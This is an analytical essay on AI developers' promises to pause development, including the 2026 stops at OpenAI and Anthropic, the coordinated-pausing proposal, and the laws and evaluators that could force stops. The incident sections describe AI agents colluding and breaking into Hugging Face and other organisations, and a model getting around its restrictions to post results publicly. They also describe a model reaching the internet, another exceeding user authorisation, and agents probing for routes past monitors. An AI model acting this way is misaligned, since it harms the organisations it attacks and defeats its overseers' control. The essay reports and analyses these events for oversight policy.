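Much of the anger at the February rewrite came from people who had believed that Anthropic could not simply drop its promise. One commenter said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses' crew bound him to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Another thought that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise.

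Karnofsky was surprised that critics offered so few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. Critics don't need people's recollections of this, which are hard to check, because Anthropic used the words "public commitment" in the policy itself. GovAI thought Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and had failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression and wished the original policy had not created it.

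The critic who recalled the talk of a mast argued that a promise can't be a commitment if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came, the critic said, because otherwise they would change the policy. A defender replied that the policy had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the chance of a later revision was a separate matter. The defender is right that the policy was clear, but the chance of a revision mattered more to anyone who relied on the promise.

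In May 2025, an Anthropic spokesperson denied to Obsolete that the company could update the policy "at any time", saying it had a defined process for changes. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2026, saying that he had first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025 and that it took a year of work. A promise that takes a year to change does restrain a company for that year, which is a long time in AI. But most of what slowed the change came from inside Anthropic, and nobody outside the company had the right to block it.

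Karnofsky's broader defence is that he always expected the policy to change a great deal. When METR first proposed such policies in 2023, it suggested escape clauses for a company whose competitors rushed ahead. He also thinks nobody knew enough in 2023 to write good rules for models several generations away. A rigid rule can force a company to make a large sacrifice for a small gain in safety, which may discredit safety work inside the company. He wants revisions to be somewhat easier than this one was, and wants people to judge each change on its merits.

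This is a reasonable defence of changing the policy, but a weaker defence of how Anthropic described the policy beforehand. A company that expects to rewrite its rules can say so prominently, so that people can decide how much to rely on those rules. GovAI, which already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, preferred that it drop the promise openly rather than take the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when this was untrue.

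Anthropic now puts more weight on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These goals are not binding, but the company reports its progress on them, and Karnofsky thinks that ambitious, achievable goals make staff work harder on safety than remote ideals do. There is some evidence for this. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September.

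Anthropic chose the goal, judged its own success, and might have done the work anyway, so this is modest evidence. Meeting the goal also gave it a better product to sell and didn't require it to stop anything. Success at such goals is little evidence of whether a company would keep a promise if doing so meant losing its lead.

In 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned promise in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as filtering biological requests very aggressively and delaying its model Mythos. Thezvi agreed that these were sacrifices but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Although a good record is a reason to trust the current leaders' judgement, a promise is supposed to protect people if that judgement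 fails or the leaders change.

### What would make a promise bind

A binding promise is one that a company keeps even when its leaders would rather break it. Anthropic's policy has some features that could help make its promises binding, but they are weak when the promise is to stop development.

Changes to a company's promise could require approval from someone outside the company. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust doesn't have to agree, but it has real influence over the board because it can appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). However, all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders can together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School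 told NPR that founders and employees could use this power in a fight over whether to hold back a model for more safety tests.

Those founders and employees have a lot of money at stake. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion between them. A Trust that they could not dissolve, with a veto over any change that weakened a promise, would bind Anthropic more tightly. It would also make a bad rule harder to fix, which is Karnofsky's worry. Limiting the veto to a few simple promises would reduce that problem.

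Anthropic could also publish its decisions earlier. It only has to publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object. If it had to give three months' notice, it could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before using it. Whenever it has a highly capable model, it could state publicly whether it thinks either promise to delay applies, and why. It could publish that conclusion even though some of its evidence about competitors would have to stay secret.

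Penalties would make breaking a promise more expensive. As Obsolete noted, Anthropic risks nothing but its reputation if it breaks its policy. The company does have a process for staff to report violations, and once a year it pays outsiders to review whether it followed its procedures. Neither carries a fine. If keeping a promise costs a company *G*, and others notice a breach with probability *q*, the penalty *F* has to satisfy

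*qF* > *G*

to make breaking it unprofitable. If a delay would cost $3 billion and the chance of detection is 0.6, the penalty must be more than $5 billion. Even that would achieve nothing if the company could cancel the promise first, so penalties depend on limits to revision.

A contract can limit a developer's freedom to revise its promise because one side can't normally change a contract alone. The developer could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it trained a model past an agreed threshold without outside approval, or its cloud provider could agree to cut off its computers. But the other party must want to enforce the contract. A cloud provider that earns money from training has little reason to, while competitors have more. A contract among several developers that took effect only once all of them had signed would also address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. They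 could still agree to release one another if stopping became expensive for all of them.

The law could require a company to follow its own published policy, but the company would then have to do only what the policy says. Under its current policy, Anthropic could continue development during a close race with a careless competitor without breaking any promise to stop.

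## When developers did stop, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some of their work several times. The developer made the decision itself each time, usually when no promise required it. All the stops in the table took place in 2026. When their models reached capability thresholds in 2025, the two companies added safeguards and carried on. Most of the stops came after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

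| Stop | What set it off | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restarting | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-running model, disclosed in July | Misbehaviour that tests had missed | Staff's use of the model | Work with other models | Undisclosed | New tests and monitoring | No |
| OpenAI: after the Hugging Face attack, July to August | The attack, and early results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; some inference | Smaller runs and evaluations | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Only the attack itself |
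| OpenAI: Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Astra work that missed new security requirements | Astra work that met them | Varied by task | Meeting the requirements | Outside tests of the model planned |
| OpenAI: most capable models, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training and much internal use | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | Flaws fixed, better monitoring | Partly; fixes unverified |
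| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal alignment tests | Planned October release | Use of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | More safety work | Yes, since a release is public |
| Anthropic: Mythos, February to June | Safety concerns | General release | Other development | Four months | New safeguards against misuse | Yes, for the release |
| Anthropic: summer | Claude's break-ins at three organisations | Outside cyber tests, some in-house tests, some training | Other training | Several weeks for training; no end date for outside tests | New containment measures | No |
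| Anthropic: release and internal use, disclosed in November | Misuse filters below the company's standard; unfinished testing | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | Limited internal use, sale of older models | Open-ended | Better filters, monitoring and controls | Only the release |
| Anthropic: pretraining, November to January | Precaution | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Anthropic satisfied with its progress | Perhaps, by embedded evaluators |

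Only the August halt to some work on Astra clearly followed a capability threshold that the developer had published in advance. Three stops followed real incidents, and two followed misbehaviour that staff saw in tests or internal use. In the other three cases, Anthropic decided that its protections were not yet good enough.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data processing systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of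 them joined the attack. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

OpenAI's thresholds would not have made it halt in time, because it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High in cybersecurity. A model can evidently attack a real company without reaching the Critical level. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered riskiest, and so did not cover all other work in which models could use tools.

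After pausing risky inference in its research clusters, OpenAI soon restored a limited way for models to run code, then decided task by task what else could resume. According to its September account, after the attack it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to harden the systems used for training. The attack was probably the main reason for this second pause, although Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Preliminary results for Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, had also worried OpenAI and made the pause more urgent.

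The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. According to Fortune, it had also deactivated another unreleased, unnamed model that played a key role in the attack. Deactivation is a more complete stop than a pause, but it affected only one model.

OpenAI set up a small conditional pause inside its training system. If its monitors find that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An ambiguous result therefore leads to a stop, which is the opposite of what happens in Karnofsky's grey zone. Such a rule is easier to accept for one task than for a whole company, because a false alarm is much less disruptive.

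The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers. With a fixed budget, the monitored work would run at 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its former rate, the equivalent of losing 61 days a year. OpenAI can buy more computing power to make up for this, but the conditions for restarting can slow a developer more than the pause itself.

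### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

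OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Some training and testing already met the requirements and continued. On 18 August a significant number of tasks were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

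OpenAI's pause was narrower than the framework's phrase "halt further development" suggests. OpenAI specified security requirements and paused only the work that did not meet them. But it acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack, and had done something similar with an operating system. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

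Much of the case for release came from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks alongside tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the absence of attempts in testing doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Astra may also have recognised the tests, which OpenAI had modelled on the Hugging Face attack.

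The August halt is the best example of the evaluation route working as its defenders hoped. A published threshold led to a stop within a day, before the model had caused any known harm. However, OpenAI was already tightening its security after the Hugging Face attack and had a strong reason to look careful. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman explained the slowdown by saying OpenAI had always promised to act if "we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That is a broader judgement than whether a score has passed a threshold. It is hard to know whether the same test result would have stopped any work if OpenAI had been under less pressure.

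### When tests missed the problem

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not detected. In one case, staff told it to report its results only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messages. The model got around its restrictions and also posted the results publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. OpenAI paused internal access and then built new tests from the failures it had seen, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

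OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews all the model's actions in a task together instead of separately. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

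Tommcgrath argued in 2023 that repeated testing would make people better at stopping, and something like that happened here. But the useful information came from letting the model act, and OpenAI couldn't undo some of the consequences. It quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but others had already seen the model's idea and used it in their own work. The idea, a better method for training a small language model, was harmless. If the model had published something dangerous, pausing access afterwards would not have helped.

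Outsiders learned of the stop on 20 July, several weeks after OpenAI began restoring access. OpenAI said it had not seen this model seriously circumvent safeguards since then. The next day, it announced that other safeguards had failed at Hugging Face.

The pause of 20 September, after a research model got onto the internet, was broader and lasted 11 days. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, the agents that tested its defences during the pause found ways to move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a more difficult route.

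The incident happened 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run with stronger isolation from the internet. OpenAI contained it, so some of the new protections worked. But in August the company had judged its research systems safe enough for large-scale training, and at least one of them had a serious weakness. Its October judgement that it could restart again deserves less trust for the same reason, especially as The Straits Times reported three weeks later that the outside reviewers had not verified its fixes to the weaknesses they had found.

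During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do. None of OpenAI's published capability thresholds covers this behaviour, and testing for it requires the kind of safety evaluation that Hubinger said in 2023 researchers did not yet know how to do. OpenAI's tests can evidently give some models a bad result, and the company acted on this one, but that doesn't show that a model with a good result is safe.

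### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic checked 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had then paused several kinds of work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that these included some training of unreleased models, which was paused for several weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the training pause applied to its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

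Anthropic had also stopped outside organisations from testing the cyber abilities of its models before release. It paused its in-house tests only briefly and resumed them with new protections, but it gave no date for resuming the outside ones, Gizmodo reported. Halting a test in which a model might attack someone is sensible, but it doesn't halt development, and it can make dangerous development harder to notice. If a company keeps training while outsiders can't test its models, warnings can come only from the company itself.

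Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had product teams pause new features. Each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's policy did not require it to delay its own products for security.

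Outsiders could not follow any of this as it happened. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Just over two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused some training. Both statements can be true, because a company can pause one kind of training without pausing its best models. But someone who read only the first would have thought OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic was not.

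Two other stops involved Anthropic's Mythos models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Claude Fable 5, the first of these models to go on general release, had new safeguards against misuse and passed risky requests to an older model. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos for all users after the US government claimed there was a jailbreak risk, as ITPro reported in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. This is the only time Anthropic is known to have withdrawn its most advanced released models, and it did so after pressure from outside. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic warned that if such government action became standard, it could stop every frontier developer from releasing new models.

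### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November covered the six-week pretraining delay, the hold on general release, and the hold on one model's full internal use. Some news reports confused them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, applies the six weeks to the release, for which the essay gives no date.

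The hold on release comes closest to the evaluation route. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and did not release the models they were meant to protect. But it hadn't published the standard in advance, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or whether Anthropic might lower the standard to meet a commercial deadline. Amodei made clear that the pretraining delay was purely a precaution.

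During the delay, Anthropic has moved staff to safety projects and fixed more than 18,000 security issues it found in its own systems, and it is reviewing the training data with alignment in mind, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. This work is hard to fake entirely, but the number of issues alone is a poor measure of progress, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

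### Was it a delay at all?

Archimedes suspected that Anthropic might only have reached a natural break between training runs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the related objection that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when it is satisfied. The 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

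The same article contains the best evidence that the delay was real. In its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement to investors can have legal consequences, so the author accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic chose the delay at least 15 days before it decided, on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for automated research. So that decision can't have caused the delay, although it may have affected its length.

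In the thread that StanislavKrym started, Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone on its staff would probably expose it. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay, since many employees would know, but a weaker one to the suspicion that it presented a convenient gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. That wouldn't require anyone to lie about dates, and few employees might know all the reasons for the decision.

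Embedded evaluators could settle more of this from Anthropic's records, and the company has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property, as thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The evidence so far suggests that the schedule did change for security reasons, but Anthropic is the only source for how much.

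### Were the stops long enough to matter?

Pausing pretraining for six weeks may hardly slow dangerous AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The median delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimated delay is short because other research continues during the pause and pretraining is only one source of progress.

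If ability doubles every four months, halting all progress for six weeks would leave ability about 21% lower at any later date than it would have been without the halt. A delay of two and a half days would leave it about 1.4% lower. A pause in one activity can therefore have a small fraction of the effect of a general halt of the same length. Lifland wants something much closer to a general halt, because he thinks researchers need many years to make superintelligent AI safe.

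Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because leads in the industry are so short. If a company is three months ahead, delaying its next model by six weeks could use up half of that lead. Both estimates could be right if the pause mainly delays Anthropic's sales of its next model and only slightly delays the arrival of dangerous AI. That would make the pause an expensive way to slow AI down, but it would also suggest that Anthropic could take the time to improve its security while keeping its research nearly as advanced.

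Most of these stops were not mainly meant to slow capabilities, however. If a company delays pretraining for six weeks to secure its weights, thieves can't steal the new model before that security is in place. Eleven days may be enough to repair a faulty test environment, but not to find out whether a model that behaves well under observation also behaves well when it isn't observed. The length of a stop has to fit the problem, and developers have mostly stopped over problems they thought they could fix in weeks.

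OpenAI halted some of its frontier reinforcement learning more than once, for a total of 25 of the 72 days between its announcement of the Hugging Face attack and its restart on 1 October. The company said that securing its research had come at "great cost" and delayed frontier work, but it still released Astra in the middle of that period.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is poor evidence of what the delay cost Anthropic, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that same day. Investors may also have cared more about current products. Before it went public, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

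### What rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI paused training of its best models. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the weeks before Anthropic announced its own delay, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's essay. The companies did not coordinate these stops, and when one stopped, the others carried on with their plans.

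Anthropic feared this when it dropped its promise to stop alone, but the consequences so far have been mild. OpenAI released a leading model within weeks of its first halt. Anthropic took longer to release Mythos, and Amodei thought the wait had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, but the company remained at the front. Both companies therefore stopped for weeks, and one held back a release for months, without falling far behind rivals that continued.

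A company that halted training for longer could still fall behind. Both companies continued other research during their stops and could expect to resume training soon, so neither case shows what happens when a danger lasts longer than a company's lead over its rivals. Those rivals may also have been slower to take advantage of the stops because several had their own problems. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies.

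## Who outside a company can make it stop

After their models broke into other organisations in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves what to pause and for how long. To force a stop, an outsider needs a right to act on the evidence. Rival developers could give one another that right by contract, and governments can create it by law. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, but so far they have only access and a right to publish.

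### A pact between rivals

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how one company's failed test could oblige the others to stop. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it and delays any scheduled runs. The developer also keeps the model from customers, restricts access to similar models already released, and stops publishing related research that others could use to build the same ability. Once the other developers hear of the failure, they do the same with their own similar models. Nobody can restrict a model whose weights are public, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

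How many companies would have to stop depends on which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures, but leave the definition open. A rival with a slightly different design could carry on under a narrow definition, while under a broad one a single failed test could stop every leading company.

During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might be stricter than the one for pausing. In the earlier example of a self-copying test, a score of eight out of ten triggers the pause. If a score of seven were enough to resume, a developer could restart after a trivial change. Requiring a score of five or lower, or a wider set of tests, would make that harder.

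The four versions of the scheme give the power to enforce a pause, and to end it, to different people:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or an outside body | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
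| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least and thought the law should eventually require pauses. Until then, they favoured a shared auditor as the best compromise between what would be useful and what developers might accept. A company can break a contract, pay the penalty and keep training, so Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue or having cloud providers restrict a developer's computing power during a pause.

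A shared auditor might also avoid the problem of competition law, one of the main obstacles. If rivals agree to stop developing products, they may be restricting competition, which Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act both prohibit. American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. The auditor would tell each company that a model had failed, so the companies wouldn't have to discuss their plans with one another. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, thought this might be enough to comply with the law but recommended getting a legal opinion.

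Competition law was still an obstacle three years later. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which would require the US government to exempt them from competition law. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay within 48 hours (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*), but their companies would still need the exemption.

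A pact would also create new ways to cheat. A company in the lead could fail a test on purpose to hold up its rivals, and one that had fallen behind could do so to catch up. A developer could train its model to pass the tests without making it safer, or test one version and release another. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited was not the one OpenAI released. One remedy is to check that the tested and released models have the same hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.

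Parts of the scheme now exist, including an evaluator that works across the industry: METR has examined agents at four of the leading developers. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, and then paused some of its work. A notified rival would do much the same under the scheme, except that Anthropic was responding to its own incidents. No developer is known to have promised to stop when a competitor's model fails, and METR can't order a developer to stop.

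### What the law already allows

The European Union has the strongest powers over released models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about the most capable general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through experts. It can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

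The Act gives the Commission much less power over models before they reach the market. It exempts research, testing and development at that stage, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run. The Commission does get early notice of large runs, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law therefore holds a company to commitments that the company writes itself. Thezvi noted that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible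 Scaling Policy. A company can use this kind of separation to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that is legally binding.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei grouped both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. Anthropic had supported all three, but he now thought transparency was not enough. These state laws can help officials learn that a model is dangerous, but they don't give officials the power to block it.

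The fines are also small compared with what a stop can cost. If a delay would cost a company $3 billion, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine gives it almost no reason to accept the delay. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $60 billion in annual revenue would be $1.8 billion, which is still less than the delay would cost but too large to ignore.

The US federal government has mostly relied on requests. A 2026 executive order from Trump asks developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, and AI Central's *Free to Build* describes this access as voluntary. In September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but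 it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit.

As far as is known, none of the stops at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 was ordered under the European or state laws. The federal government came closest to forcing one in June with its warning about Fable and Mythos, so officials can evidently get a model withdrawn without a testing law. But the warning concerned released models, and Anthropic could keep training their successors.

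### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see work that happens long before release. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges, company computers and roughly the access that its own risk teams have. They would be free to talk to staff and publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. Infobae reported that the company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that merely made it look bad. OpenAI then made a similar commitment.

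The details took longer to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

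Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. But it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

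The announced terms give METR no power to stop a training run, block a release or withdraw a model. But METR can make it much harder for Anthropic to falsely claim that it has stopped something, and can embarrass the company into acting. For example, METR's November report may have influenced Anthropic's decision five days later that it had crossed its threshold for automated research.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only tell the public. The arrangement also involves only six people, each of whom would have to cover the work of roughly 880 employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent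 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell thought the arrangement was worth having but should count as a pilot.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent, since the companies choose them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, so there is some evidence that it is independent. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has much more to lose by giving the company bad news, because it has a contract with Anthropic worth $1 billion over five years.

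### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's proposals would give outside testing legal force. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which US law requires to pass technical tests. Under his plan, a qualified outsider would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for automated research that could make those dangers arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of any model whose risk was unacceptable. According to Quartz (2026), a legislative proposal Anthropic published at the same time would tie fines to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

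In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei extended the plan to the period before release. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they started training it, when they began using it internally and before general release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Government agencies or licensed private organisations would run the mandatory tests, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. He also proposed a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to improve its successors.

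The government could block a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that this power should cover internal training and deployment as well as release. The government could also block a model that has reached a capability threshold without meeting the matching safety and security standards. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a qualified agency would set the thresholds and standards, and Amodei suggests CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute. He prefers this to capping computing power.

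The second power would be more useful than the first in Karnofsky's grey zone, where neither safety nor danger has been proved. Suppose an agency sets the threshold at eight of the ten self-copying subtasks and requires a particular kind of isolated computing cluster for models that reach it. A developer whose model scores eight without such a cluster would have to stop, even if the agency couldn't show that the model was likely to escape. If the government could act only on unacceptable risk, the same uncertainty might let the developer continue.

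| Who or what | Power over released models | Power over training and internal use | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall | No clear power to halt | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | None to block | None to halt; the state receives risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | None to block | None to halt | $1 million, then $3 million |
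| White House accord | None | None | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Can publish | Can publish | None |
| Amodei's proposals | Block or reverse release | Block | Tied to global revenue |

Congress already has a narrower bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors. The assessors would judge whether a developer's published framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including during internal use. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe was imminent, a condition that would be hard to meet in the grey zone.

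Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggested that an easy way to test this would be to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

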